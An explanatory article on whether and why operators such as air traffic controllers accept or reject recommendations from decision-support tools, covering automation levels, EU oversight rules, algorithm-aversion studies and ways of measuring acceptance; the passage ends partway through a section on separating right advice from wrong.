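# When operators reject a computer's recommendations: acceptance of decision support in safety-critical work

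## What a recommendation tool for operators is and what acceptance means

A recommendation tool is a computer program that proposes a specific action to a trained person, the operator. The operator may accept, change or reject the recommendation, and is responsible for the result in each case. Air traffic controllers, pilots, hospital doctors and the engineers who run electricity grids use such tools or test prototypes of them. A rejected recommendation brings none of the benefit the tool's designers intended, so researchers have spent decades studying why operators reject advice and whether they are right to do so.

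In air traffic control, for example, controllers commonly have to keep cruising airliners at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict occurs when the projected flight paths of two aircraft bring them closer than this minimum separation. Suppose a tool predicts that two airliners at the same altitude on crossing tracks will pass 3 miles apart in about six minutes. It proposes that one of them turn 15 degrees to the right and pass behind the other. In aviation, such a proposal is usually called an advisory. The controller has a dozen other flights to watch and can spare perhaps ten seconds to consider it. If the controller accepts the advisory, the pilot is told to turn; otherwise, the conflict remains unresolved.

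A conflict between two aircraft also has more than one solution. Controllers can change the heading, altitude or speed of either aircraft or both, as researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore explain in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025). A tool may therefore propose a turn that is safe but differs from what the controller would have done.

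### Where such tools stand on the scale of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels at which a human and a computer can share a task. The table applies them to the turn in the example.

| Level | What the computer does | What becomes of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a solution alone |
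| 2–3 | Suggests several options, at level 3 in order of preference | The controller picks the turn, or something else, from a list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The controller reads the proposed turn and radios it to the pilot, or does not |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | The controller presses a key and the computer sends the instruction |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer sends the instruction unless the controller stops it in time |
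| 7–9 | Acts, and informs the human afterwards, on request or at its own discretion | The controller learns of the turn later, if at all |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The controller has no part in it |

An article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, puts the decision support that was beginning to reach controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most here because it changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Up to level 5, the aircraft flies straight on until the controller approves the turn. Aviation specialists call this management by consent, and it is how recommendation tools work. At level 6, the turn goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it, which is called management by exception. A controller who is too busy to look at the screen has in effect rejected the advice under consent and accepted it under exception,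 without having formed any opinion of it.

A single ladder is flawed because it treats noticing, judging and acting as one activity. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously readers had taken the levels, according to STS Roundtable, a network of specialists in work design. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. In the example, radar and software gather the positions and predict the conflict without the controller's help, so automation is high at the two information stages. At the decision stage, the tool only makes a suggestion. The action stage has no automation, because the controller speaks to the pilot. "Low-level automation" therefore describes how much authority the machine has, and a low-level tool may still run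 on very elaborate software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification of artificial intelligence on these four stages. In its March 2024 concept paper, Level 1A systems help the user gather and analyse information, Level 1B systems support decisions, and Level 2A systems carry out actions automatically under the user's direction. The human user keeps full authority at all three levels. That authority is partial at Level 2B and limited at Level 3A, and at Level 3B there is no user in the loop. Even a simple tool that suggests a radio frequency for the user to confirm or amend qualifies as Level 1B.

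The boundary above 1B is less clear. EASA's Level 2A covers the automatic execution of a decision the user has taken, which would seem to include the key press at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, but a note in the same paper allows some automatic execution at Level 1. Later documents have not changed the position of recommendation tools. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed four broad levels, including a Level 0 for automation that analyses information without any link to a decision, and kept support for human decisions at Level 1. A proposed new issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3.

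*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (US National Research Council, 1998) rates the automation of decisions by how far it narrows the operator's choice. On that scale, a tool that shows only its preferred option has a fairly high level of automation rather than a low one, since it has already discarded the alternatives. The report advises that controllers carry out such recommendations by hand or by voice, because doing so encourages them to review the content.

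### Why one would expect little resistance

A recommendation tool at level 4 takes no control away from the operator. Controllers are often reluctant to give up control, which would understandably turn them against a system that issues instructions on its own. With a recommendation tool, they can dismiss a bad suggestion after a few seconds' attention, and a good one saves them the work of finding a solution. One would expect operators to take the good suggestions, drop the bad ones and have few complaints.

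The German and Singaporean researchers are less confident, writing in *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* that low acceptance could lead controllers to reject advisories frequently, even when the system only recommends, and so leave the tools' full potential unused. They cite an estimate that automation and decision support could reduce controllers' workload by more than 40 per cent. Their claim about rejection is a hypothesis, and they give no rejection rate. It is plausible, though, because controllers in simulators have rejected copies of their own earlier solutions, and hospital doctors override a large share of the alerts they see.

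Two kinds of evidence are needed to test the claim that low acceptance leads operators to reject recommendations often and wastes the tool's potential. Counting rejections shows whether operators reject often, but whether potential is wasted depends on what they rejected, since a controller who turns down an unsafe turn has wasted nothing. Taken literally, the claim is also informative only if "acceptance" means something more than not rejecting, since low acceptance could not otherwise explain frequent rejection.

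### Three things called acceptance

Researchers use the word "acceptance" in several senses. One is adoption, the decision of a person or an organisation to use the tool. Managers often make this decision, long before operators see any recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in the control room of a company that runs a transmission grid. GridOptions lays out evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool issues a recommendation that operators can only accept or reject. The company has adopted GridOptions, but nobody could compute an acceptance rate for it in the ordinary sense, because there is no single recommendation to accept.

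An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation individually, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations shown that the operator accepts. Studies of air traffic conflict resolution often compare the number of advisories that controllers accepted with the number they declined. This leaves unclear how to count a controller who agreed with a right turn but made it 20 degrees instead of the recommended 15.

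Acceptance can also mean an attitude. In an EASA survey, aviation professionals rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average. About two thirds rejected at least one use, in the sense that they disliked the idea; none of them had an actual recommendation to act on.

A tool can be accepted in one of these senses but not another. A hospital can adopt an alert system whose alerts its doctors mostly override. Controllers may follow a tool they think poorly of when they are too busy to work out anything better, and may reject an advisory from a tool they like because of information the software doesn't have. These kinds of acceptance also influence one another. The DLR and Nanyang survey discusses a paradox that Carl Westin and colleagues had pointed out: operators may come to trust a system only by using it, but may be unwilling to use a system they do not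 already trust.

The most sensible reading of the survey's claim is that controllers who think poorly of a tool will turn down its advice, including advice that would have helped them. Showing this link between attitude and behaviour requires a questionnaire to measure the attitude, a log of decisions to record the behaviour, and some judgement of the advice itself.

### Disuse and misuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularised the terms "disuse" and "misuse" for two ways of misjudging how much to rely on automation. Disuse means relying on it too little, as when an air traffic controller rejects a safe and efficient turn recommended by the tool and spends the next minute finding a worse one. Misuse means relying on it too much, as when the controller approves a recommended turn into the path of another aircraft because the tool has been right all morning. Appropriate acceptance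 means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

An acceptance rate does not distinguish between these. A controller who rejects two advisories in ten has a rate of 80 per cent whether those two were the tool's only mistakes or its best advice. Even sorting advice into right and wrong is imprecise. With the crossing airliners, the proposed turn and the controller's own solution, a climb of 1,000 feet for one of them, may have been equally safe. Calling that rejection disuse would be harsh, since it lost only a little time and perhaps some fuel.

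A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement. The DLR and Nanyang survey warns developers that a system designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive and lead controllers into bad or even dangerous decisions. It adds that researchers working on decision support for air traffic control have so far given this problem little attention.

### Why the tools stay advisory

Planners once expected computers to do much more than advise controllers. According to the DLR and Nanyang survey, a US advisory committee in 1969 wanted highly automated air traffic control to be operating between 1995 and 2020, with computers doing about 75 to 80 per cent of the tasks. In 1987 Hunt and Zellweger predicted that after 1995 computers would manage routine operations on their own and send clearances directly to aircraft, while controllers supervised and handled exceptions. None of this happened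 on schedule, and controllers in the upper airspace still solve conflicts themselves.

Operators can refuse a computer's recommendation partly because they are responsible for safety. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that in air traffic management, human operators, from the people who plan traffic flows to the controller at the radar screen, are ultimately responsible for operational safety. Someone who will have to answer for a collision must be able to refuse an instruction that would cause it.

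The National Research Council panel reached a similar position because of concerns about human performance. It recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it wanted automation to do no more than suggest a preferred option, and anyone proposing more would have to show how the design keeps operators from losing vigilance, awareness of the traffic and manual skill. *Automation*, a chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, on the ground that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it.

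European law will soon protect the power to refuse as well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", enables the people overseeing it to decide not to use it in any particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

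Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left its wording unchanged but postponed its application because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only suggests ways to save fuel might be excluded on that ground, but one that proposes turns to keep aircraft apart could hardly be.

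The requirements apply to civil aviation indirectly, because the European Commission has to take them into account when it adopts acts under the EU's aviation safety regulation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and so include recommendation tools. EASA planned a second proposal to add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

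Article 14 also treats relying too much and relying too little differently, which matters for the survey's claim. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output, particularly with systems that provide recommendations. It has no matching provision on relying too little, although EASA lists both over-trust and under-trust among the difficulties that AI brings to aviation.

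## Why operators reject good advice, and what rejection costs

Suppose the computer proposes a good turn for the two crossing airliners and the controller still rejects it. Researchers have several explanations, which lead to different predictions about who rejects advice, when they reject it, and whether experience with the tool helps. Some of the explanations also imply that very little is lost by rejecting the advice.

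### Trust in the tool and confidence in oneself

Psychologists have long held that people leave a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do it by hand. John Lee and Neville Moray developed this idea in the early 1990s, in experiments where people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. Victor Riley listed other influences, including perceived risk and fatigue. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues described people as comparing the machine's perceived reliability with their own, a judgement that cognitive, social and motivational biases can distort. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on air traffic controllers, describes this comparison as central to theories of automation use.

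If the theory is right, two controllers with the same opinion of a tool may treat it differently because one is more confident in their own skill. Operators should also reject more advice on tasks they find easy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found something like this in *Algorithm Aversion*, where 206 people chose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target, were less likely to choose the model than those who had to be more exact. Their confidence in the model was about the same as everyone else's (2.84 against 2.73 on a five-point scale), but their confidence in themselves was clearly higher (3.20 against 2.67).

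Every operator is an expert, and expertise probably also makes people more likely to reject a computer's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), in its summary of the literature, describes aversion to algorithms as often stronger among experts. Whether an expert's rejection is a loss depends on whether the expert is better than the tool.

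Trust depends on more than a tool's error rate. In their review *Trust in automation*, John Lee and Katrina See distinguish three routes to trust. People reason from evidence (analytic), judge by resemblance to things they know (analogical) and go by feeling (affective). Parasuraman and Riley warn in *Humans and Automation* that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation.

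Because trust comes from use and use requires trust, rejection should be most common when a tool is new, and it may then sustain itself. A controller who rejects a recommended turn never finds out that the aircraft would have passed safely, and so gains no evidence in the tool's favour. Westin notes that rejection can begin at first exposure, perhaps before an operator has used the technology. To reduce rejection in this introductory phase, he proposes strategic conformance, a match between the tool's way of solving problems and the individual operator's, and has tested it on controllers.

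All this assumes that use builds trust. Use also exposes mistakes, and the experiments on algorithm aversion show what can happen then.

### Optimal solutions and workable ones

Programs that resolve conflicts between aircraft typically calculate a single solution that is optimal by some mathematical standard, such as the smallest deviation from the route. Controllers mostly use rules of thumb and stop looking once they have a solution that is good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. Westin points out that this difference can make an optimised solution hard for a controller to evaluate, because nothing in the solution shows why the program selected it.

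On this account, operators reject advice because it is unfamiliar, even when they don't generally distrust the tool or think highly of themselves. Rejection should be common where a problem has many workable solutions, but it should also do little harm there, as when an operator chooses the climb over the turn for the two airliners.

Advice has to match the controller's timing as well as their choice of manoeuvre. A controller who sees a possible conflict can act at once, which removes the need to keep watching it, or wait until the situation is clearer. Controllers shift between the two as their workload changes, whereas the software generally applies fixed thresholds. For example, controllers felt that the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), an aid for detecting conflicts, was too slow because its advice often came after they had detected the conflict themselves. According to a study of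 its adoption that Westin cites, they rejected it in conflict situations because it did not reflect the way they managed traffic. They still used it to replace paper flight strips and to amend routes.

Controllers may doubt a program's advice even when the program imitates their own strategies. The designers of the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) built a library of controllers' strategies and had the software offer a ranked list of about four solutions, intended to suit at least 80 per cent of controllers. In small-scale tests, experienced controllers generally liked it, but they frequently investigated the quality of the proposals, sometimes doubted that a proposal would solve the conflict, and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred. Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring changes of altitude.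 A list that suits most controllers may therefore not suit the one using it, and reading it takes time.

### Checking the advice and answering for it

Checking a recommendation takes work, even when the operator has nothing against the tool. To responsibly accept a turn from CORA's list, a controller has to confirm that it solves the conflict, doesn't create another one with a third aircraft, and fits the plan for the rest of the sector. These checks are a good part of the work of finding a solution in the first place. A controller who already has a workable solution in mind may reasonably decide not to bother.

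Rejection should then rise with the complexity of the advice and with time pressure. But time pressure can also reduce rejection, because operators who are short of time may accept advice without checking it. A rise in acceptance during busy periods could therefore mean that the tool is helping most when operators most need it, or that they have stopped checking its advice.

Being responsible for the outcome makes it harder for operators to accept advice without checking it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), a study of advice to military cadets, cites research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. Under management by consent, approving a bad turn is an action the controller can be blamed for, whereas rejecting a good turn and then solving the conflict in the usual way gives no one cause to complain. Dietvorst and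 colleagues cite another reason for caution: people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human.

An operator with these incentives would reject advice whenever a mistake made by following the tool looks worse than one made on their own judgment. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from research on blame in general, and neither paper measured whether operators reject advice to protect themselves.

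Rejection can also lead to an action that the advice would have prevented. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own incorrect judgement. A preference for inaction cannot explain that case. Kahn and colleagues cite it to argue that rejecting correct output can do as much harm as following incorrect output, although international agreements on military AI concentrate on the latter.

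### Algorithm aversion

The explanations so far would more or less apply to advice from a colleague too, but algorithm aversion is specific to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues use the term for choosing a human forecaster over a superior algorithm, and they attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used facts about real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how each would later rank among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same facts. Before the main task, one group practised on 15 applicants and saw how accurate their own predictions were. A second group saw only how the model did, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose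 whether to be paid for the model's next ten predictions or their own, at a dollar for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model, against $1.38 by using their own predictions. Yet those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Participants who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not reliably reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

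Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, that asked people to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice the model's error. A fifth study, with 354 participants, found the pattern again when people chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so vanity alone cannot account for it. In the smaller online study, however, the effect was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform people, and the researchers ran the larger one partly because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

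The effect can also be fairly small. In the larger online study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63 per cent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. Most of those who had seen it perform were still willing to use it, even though they knew it made mistakes.

People may give more weight to a machine's mistakes because they expect too much of it. The control group in the larger online study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it ranked 6 exactly. The data contradict an older suggestion that people expect an algorithm to be better on average but hope a human might be perfect, since participants in every condition thought the model more likely to be exactly right. Participants also rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio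 (2022) examined that belief in seven preregistered studies and found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their errors.

Unlike an operator with a recommendation tool, these participants had to choose once, in advance, between handing over ten decisions and receiving no help. In the terms used for operators, that choice is closer to adoption than to acceptance. The controller would face a similar choice if he or she had to decide in the morning whether the computer would solve all of the day's conflicts.

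Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey relaxed this condition in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal version 2018). Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could use the model's forecasts only as they stood, while others could make limited changes to them. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison in a preregistered study in which participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals.

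| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change its forecasts | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Bohlen and colleagues, 280 people online | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bicycles) |

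The amount of control hardly mattered. Participants chose the model about as often when they could move its forecasts by 2 percentiles, a small change when the model is off by 17.5, as when they could move them by 10. People who could make changes also made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had been free to adjust the forecasts in the first round were more likely to choose the model again for the second, after learning how they had done.

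One more group in the laboratory experiment was in the situation most like an operator's. These participants saw the model's forecast for each student and could follow it, change it or ignore it. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average. The average difference was 19 percentiles in the group that had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, and everyone in that group made their forecasts without seeing the model's. People who could use the advice as they liked did use it. Operators with a recommendation tool already have that freedom, so if they still reject a lot of advice, reluctance to give up control is unlikely to be the main reason.

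Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would choose the model more often if they could see how it worked. Charts showing the effect of temperature, time of day and the other inputs made little difference. With the charts, 64 per cent of participants chose the model, compared with 60 per cent without them, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

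None of these participants was a trained operator. Kahn and colleagues came a little closer by testing 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy, who had seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most of their answers, the cadets received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested, so they evidently cared about the adviser's record. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made no reliable difference (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). These percentages are not acceptance rates, because the recommendation often agreed with the cadet's first answer.

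According to *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people tend to prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative questions and humans for subjective ones. Keeping aircraft 5 nautical miles apart is a highly quantitative task, so a general dislike of algorithms should be weaker there than in psychotherapy, for example. Attempts to reduce this dislike have had modest success. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments in various domains, found that the interventions tested had an overall effect of 0.23.

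Algorithm aversion is most useful for explaining how operators respond after they see a tool make a mistake. If a tool recommends one bad turn, operators may lose more trust in it than they would in a colleague who recommended the same turn. There is much less support for algorithm aversion as a general explanation of why professionals reject advice.

### When rejection is reasonable

A tool that recommends how to resolve a conflict must first predict the conflict, and an operator should usually reject the recommendation if the predicted conflict is not real. How often a tool makes such recommendations depends heavily on how rare real conflicts are.

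A tool can detect 99 per cent of dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless ones, yet still give mostly false warnings if dangerous cases are rare. If 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 cases include 100 dangerous ones, and the tool flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 harmless cases, which makes 999 false alarms. The operator therefore sees 1,098 warnings, of which 99, or about 9 per cent, are true.

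With a tool that most people would call 99 per cent accurate, an operator who dismissed every alarm as false could still be right about 91 times in 100. We should therefore sometimes expect competent operators to have a high rejection rate. Repeated false alarms may also make operators less responsive to true ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

A flagged case still deserves a look, because it is some 90 times as likely to be dangerous as a case picked at random. If the only choice is between acting and not acting, acting on every warning is worthwhile when a missed danger does more than about ten times as much harm as an unnecessary action, because there are roughly ten false alarms for each true one. This is easily true when the danger is a possible collision and the action makes a flight slightly longer. It may well not be true for a doctor weighing a small risk from a drug against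 the harm of withholding it.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a warning, but the system will then miss more real dangers. If the false-alarm rate in the example fell to 0.1 per cent and sensitivity somehow stayed the same, about half of the warnings would be true. Westin reports that researchers have blamed badly chosen thresholds for the disuse of conflict detection tools, some of which gave too many false warnings while others missed conflicts. He also mentions large uncertainties in the algorithms, which make their proposed solutions unreliable. Operators who reject the output of a tool with these faults are judging the tool correctly.

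Operators may also improve on advice that is roughly right. Bohlen and colleagues report that in the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted rentals more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Most departures from the model still made the forecasts worse. A change to a recommendation therefore proves neither aversion nor skill until someone compares the result with what the tool proposed.

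### What a rejection costs

The loss from a rejection depends on what the operator does instead. Let p be the chance that the tool's recommendation is right, and q the chance that the operator succeeds alone. Let aR be the chance that the operator accepts a right recommendation, and aW the chance of accepting a wrong one. The operator and the tool together can succeed in three ways: the operator accepts right advice, rejects right advice but finds another solution that works, or rejects wrong advice and finds a solution that works. Adding these up gives

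joint success = p·aR + p(1 − aR)q + (1 − p)(1 − aW)q

Suppose the tool is right 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.9) and the operator alone would succeed 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8). The outcome depends on which recommendations the operator accepts.

| What the operator accepts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Half, at random | 45 | 5 | 85 |
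| Half, all of it right | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Half, including all the wrong advice | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Everything | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| All the right advice and none of the wrong | 90 | 0 | 98 |

Three of these operators accept 50 per cent of the advice, but their success rates range from 80 to 90 per cent. The one who accepts every piece of wrong advice does no better than an operator without a tool. An operator who accepts all the advice does as well as one who accepts half of it and always chooses correctly.

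Rearranging the formula shows why:

joint success = q + p·aR(1 − q) − (1 − p)aW·q

Each acceptance of right advice adds 1 − q, here 0.2, because the operator would have succeeded anyway in 80 per cent of such cases. Each acceptance of wrong advice subtracts q, here 0.8, so one bad acceptance cancels four good ones. Accepting a recommendation therefore helps on average only if the chance that it is right exceeds q, the operator's own chance of success. This is again the comparison between trust and self-confidence, and operators who follow this rule go wrong only when they misjudge the tool or themselves.

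A rejection does less harm when the operator is more skilled. With q at 0.95, rejecting a correct recommendation lowers the chance of success by only 0.05, and accepting half of the advice at random would lower joint success from 95 to 92.5 per cent. Skilled controllers may well be in this position when they handle a routine conflict.

The formula assumes that q is the same whether the tool is right or wrong, which may not be true in practice. Some problems are hard for both computers and humans, so the operator's solution is least reliable when the tool is wrong. If the operator succeeded in only 40 per cent of those cases, the best possible result in the table would fall from 98 to 94. In other cases the operator may have information that the software lacks, such as a pilot's request to avoid a storm, and do especially well when the tool is wrong. The formula also counts every accepted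 wrong recommendation as a failure, although another safeguard might catch some of them.

Designers also can't count on raising aR without raising aW. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow more wrong advice from a tool that is constantly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Anything that makes operators more willing to accept advice in general is likely to raise both numbers.

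Whether a tool saves time also depends on how often operators accept its recommendations. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes c seconds, whether or not the operator accepts it, and that accepting it saves the s seconds the operator would have spent finding a solution. If a is the acceptance rate, the tool saves an average of a·s − c seconds per recommendation, so it saves time only when a is greater than c/s.

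If checking a recommendation takes 10 seconds and working out a solution takes 25, the controller must accept more than 40 per cent of recommendations to save time. At 50 per cent, the controller saves an average of 2.5 seconds per recommendation. Adding an explanation that takes another 5 seconds to read would raise the threshold to 60 per cent and turn that saving into a loss of 2.5 seconds, unless the explanation also led the controller to accept more recommendations. The loss might still be worthwhile if the explanation helped the controller spot wrong advice. If advice arrives after the controller has already worked out a solution, as could happen with a tool as slow as controllers felt URET to be, there is almost no solution time left to save, and no acceptance rate can make up for the time spent reading the advice.

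## Measuring acceptance from operators' decisions

Whether a tool saves time depends on its acceptance rate, but two analysts can calculate very different rates from the same decisions if they treat changed and unanswered recommendations differently. An acceptance rate also does not show whether the operator was right. Researchers have developed other measures, but most need more information than a tool normally collects.

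### What counts as accepted

Suppose a tool shows a controller 100 advisories. The controller accepts 50 unchanged, adjusts 30 (by ordering a slightly larger turn, for example) and rejects 20. The acceptance rate is 50 per cent if adjustments count as rejections and 80 per cent if they count as acceptances. Both rules are defensible, because the lower figure measures how often the controller used the tool's answer unchanged and the higher one measures how often the controller used its basic idea.

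Unanswered advisories cause a similar problem. Suppose the controller had let those 30 advisories expire instead of nudging them. Under management by consent, an analyst could count them as rejections, which gives 50 per cent, or leave them out, which gives 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent. Under management by exception, silence counts as consent, so the computer would carry out 80 of the 100 advisories, a rate of 80 per cent. The controller might have disagreed with the expired advisories, not seen them, been busy elsewhere or already solved the conflicts. Reporting unanswered advice as a separate category is safer.

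The acceptance rate also depends on whether the analyst counts advisories or conflicts. A tool that updates its advice as the aircraft move might issue four advisories for one conflict. If the controller ignores the first three and accepts the fourth, the acceptance rate is 25 per cent when counted by advisory and 100 per cent when counted by conflict.

### Grades, seconds and miles

With a finer scale, researchers don't have to choose between two totals. Westin, Borst and colleagues used one in simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The examples in the table assume the tool advised turning aircraft A 15 degrees to the right.

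| Response | What the controller keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Everything | A turns 15 degrees right |
| Nudge | The aircraft, the type of instruction and the direction | A turns 20 degrees right |
| Adjust | The aircraft and the type of instruction | A turns left |
| Change | The aircraft | A climbs |
| Reject | Possibly nothing | B turns instead |

The grades have an order, but the steps between them are not equal. Turning left instead of right may be a completely different plan, such as passing in front of the other aircraft instead of behind it. Averaging the grades like marks from 1 to 5 would therefore make little sense. The results also depend on what the software lets controllers do. In the Italian simulation, controllers could not reject an advisory, whatever they thought of it, because there was no reject button and they could not solve the conflict by moving the other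 aircraft.

Westin and colleagues also measured response time, from the moment the advisory appeared until the controller pressed a button to execute or reject it. A quick acceptance may mean the controller recognised a good solution or didn't check it, and a slow one may reflect careful checking or a busy moment. Some people are slower than others, so the researchers compared each controller's times with that controller's average. Because timing stops at the button press, the measure leaves out the time a controller spends finding another solution after a rejection.

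One study measured how far controllers departed from the tool's advice as the difference between the separation the tool proposed and the separation the controller achieved. If the tool proposes that two aircraft pass 8 nautical miles apart and the controller has them pass 6 miles apart, the difference is 2 miles, although both solutions respect the 5-mile minimum. This measure picks up changes that a count of acceptances would miss. However, a controller who achieved 8 miles by turning the other aircraft, not the one the tool suggested, would score zero, the same as a controller who followed the advice exactly.

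### Weight of advice

An action close to the advice does not prove that the advice had any influence, because the operator may have planned it anyway. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) makes this point about people who predict numbers with the help of a model, and measures how far they move from their first answer. The usual formula, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer (1997), is

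weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a controller plans a 10° turn, is advised to turn 20° and orders 14°, the order has moved 4 of the 10 degrees towards the advice. The weight given to the advice is therefore 0.4. Two controllers who both order 19° after the same advice may have given it different weights. If one had planned 10°, the weight is 0.9, but if the other had already planned 19°, it is 0.

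| Planned | Advised | Ordered | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20° | 10° | 0 |
| 10° | 20° | 15° | 0.5 |
| 10° | 20° | 20° | 1 |
| 10° | 20° | 8° | −0.2 |
| 10° | 20° | 23° | 1.3 |
| 19° | 20° | 22° | 3 |
| 20° | 20° | 20° | Undefined |

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. In the sixth row, a change of 3 degrees produces a weight of 3. Researchers often replace values outside the range with the nearest limit, as the GPT study did. The controller who moved away from the advice and ordered 8° then gets the same score as one who ignored it.

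The weight operators give advice also depends on how far it is from their own plan. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people may heavily discount advice that is far from their own opinion. A tool could therefore get a low average weight because it proposes unfamiliar solutions, even if operators trust it as much as other tools.

Weight of advice works only for quantities. If the controller planned a climb and the tool proposes a turn, there is no halfway point between them. For such choices, researchers commonly use the switch fraction, which is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). Neither measure distinguishes moving towards good advice from moving towards bad advice.

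### Separating right advice from wrong

Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations and someone later establishes that 160 were right and 40 wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong advice | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Four different percentages follow from these counts:

- The acceptance rate is 140/200, or 70 per cent.
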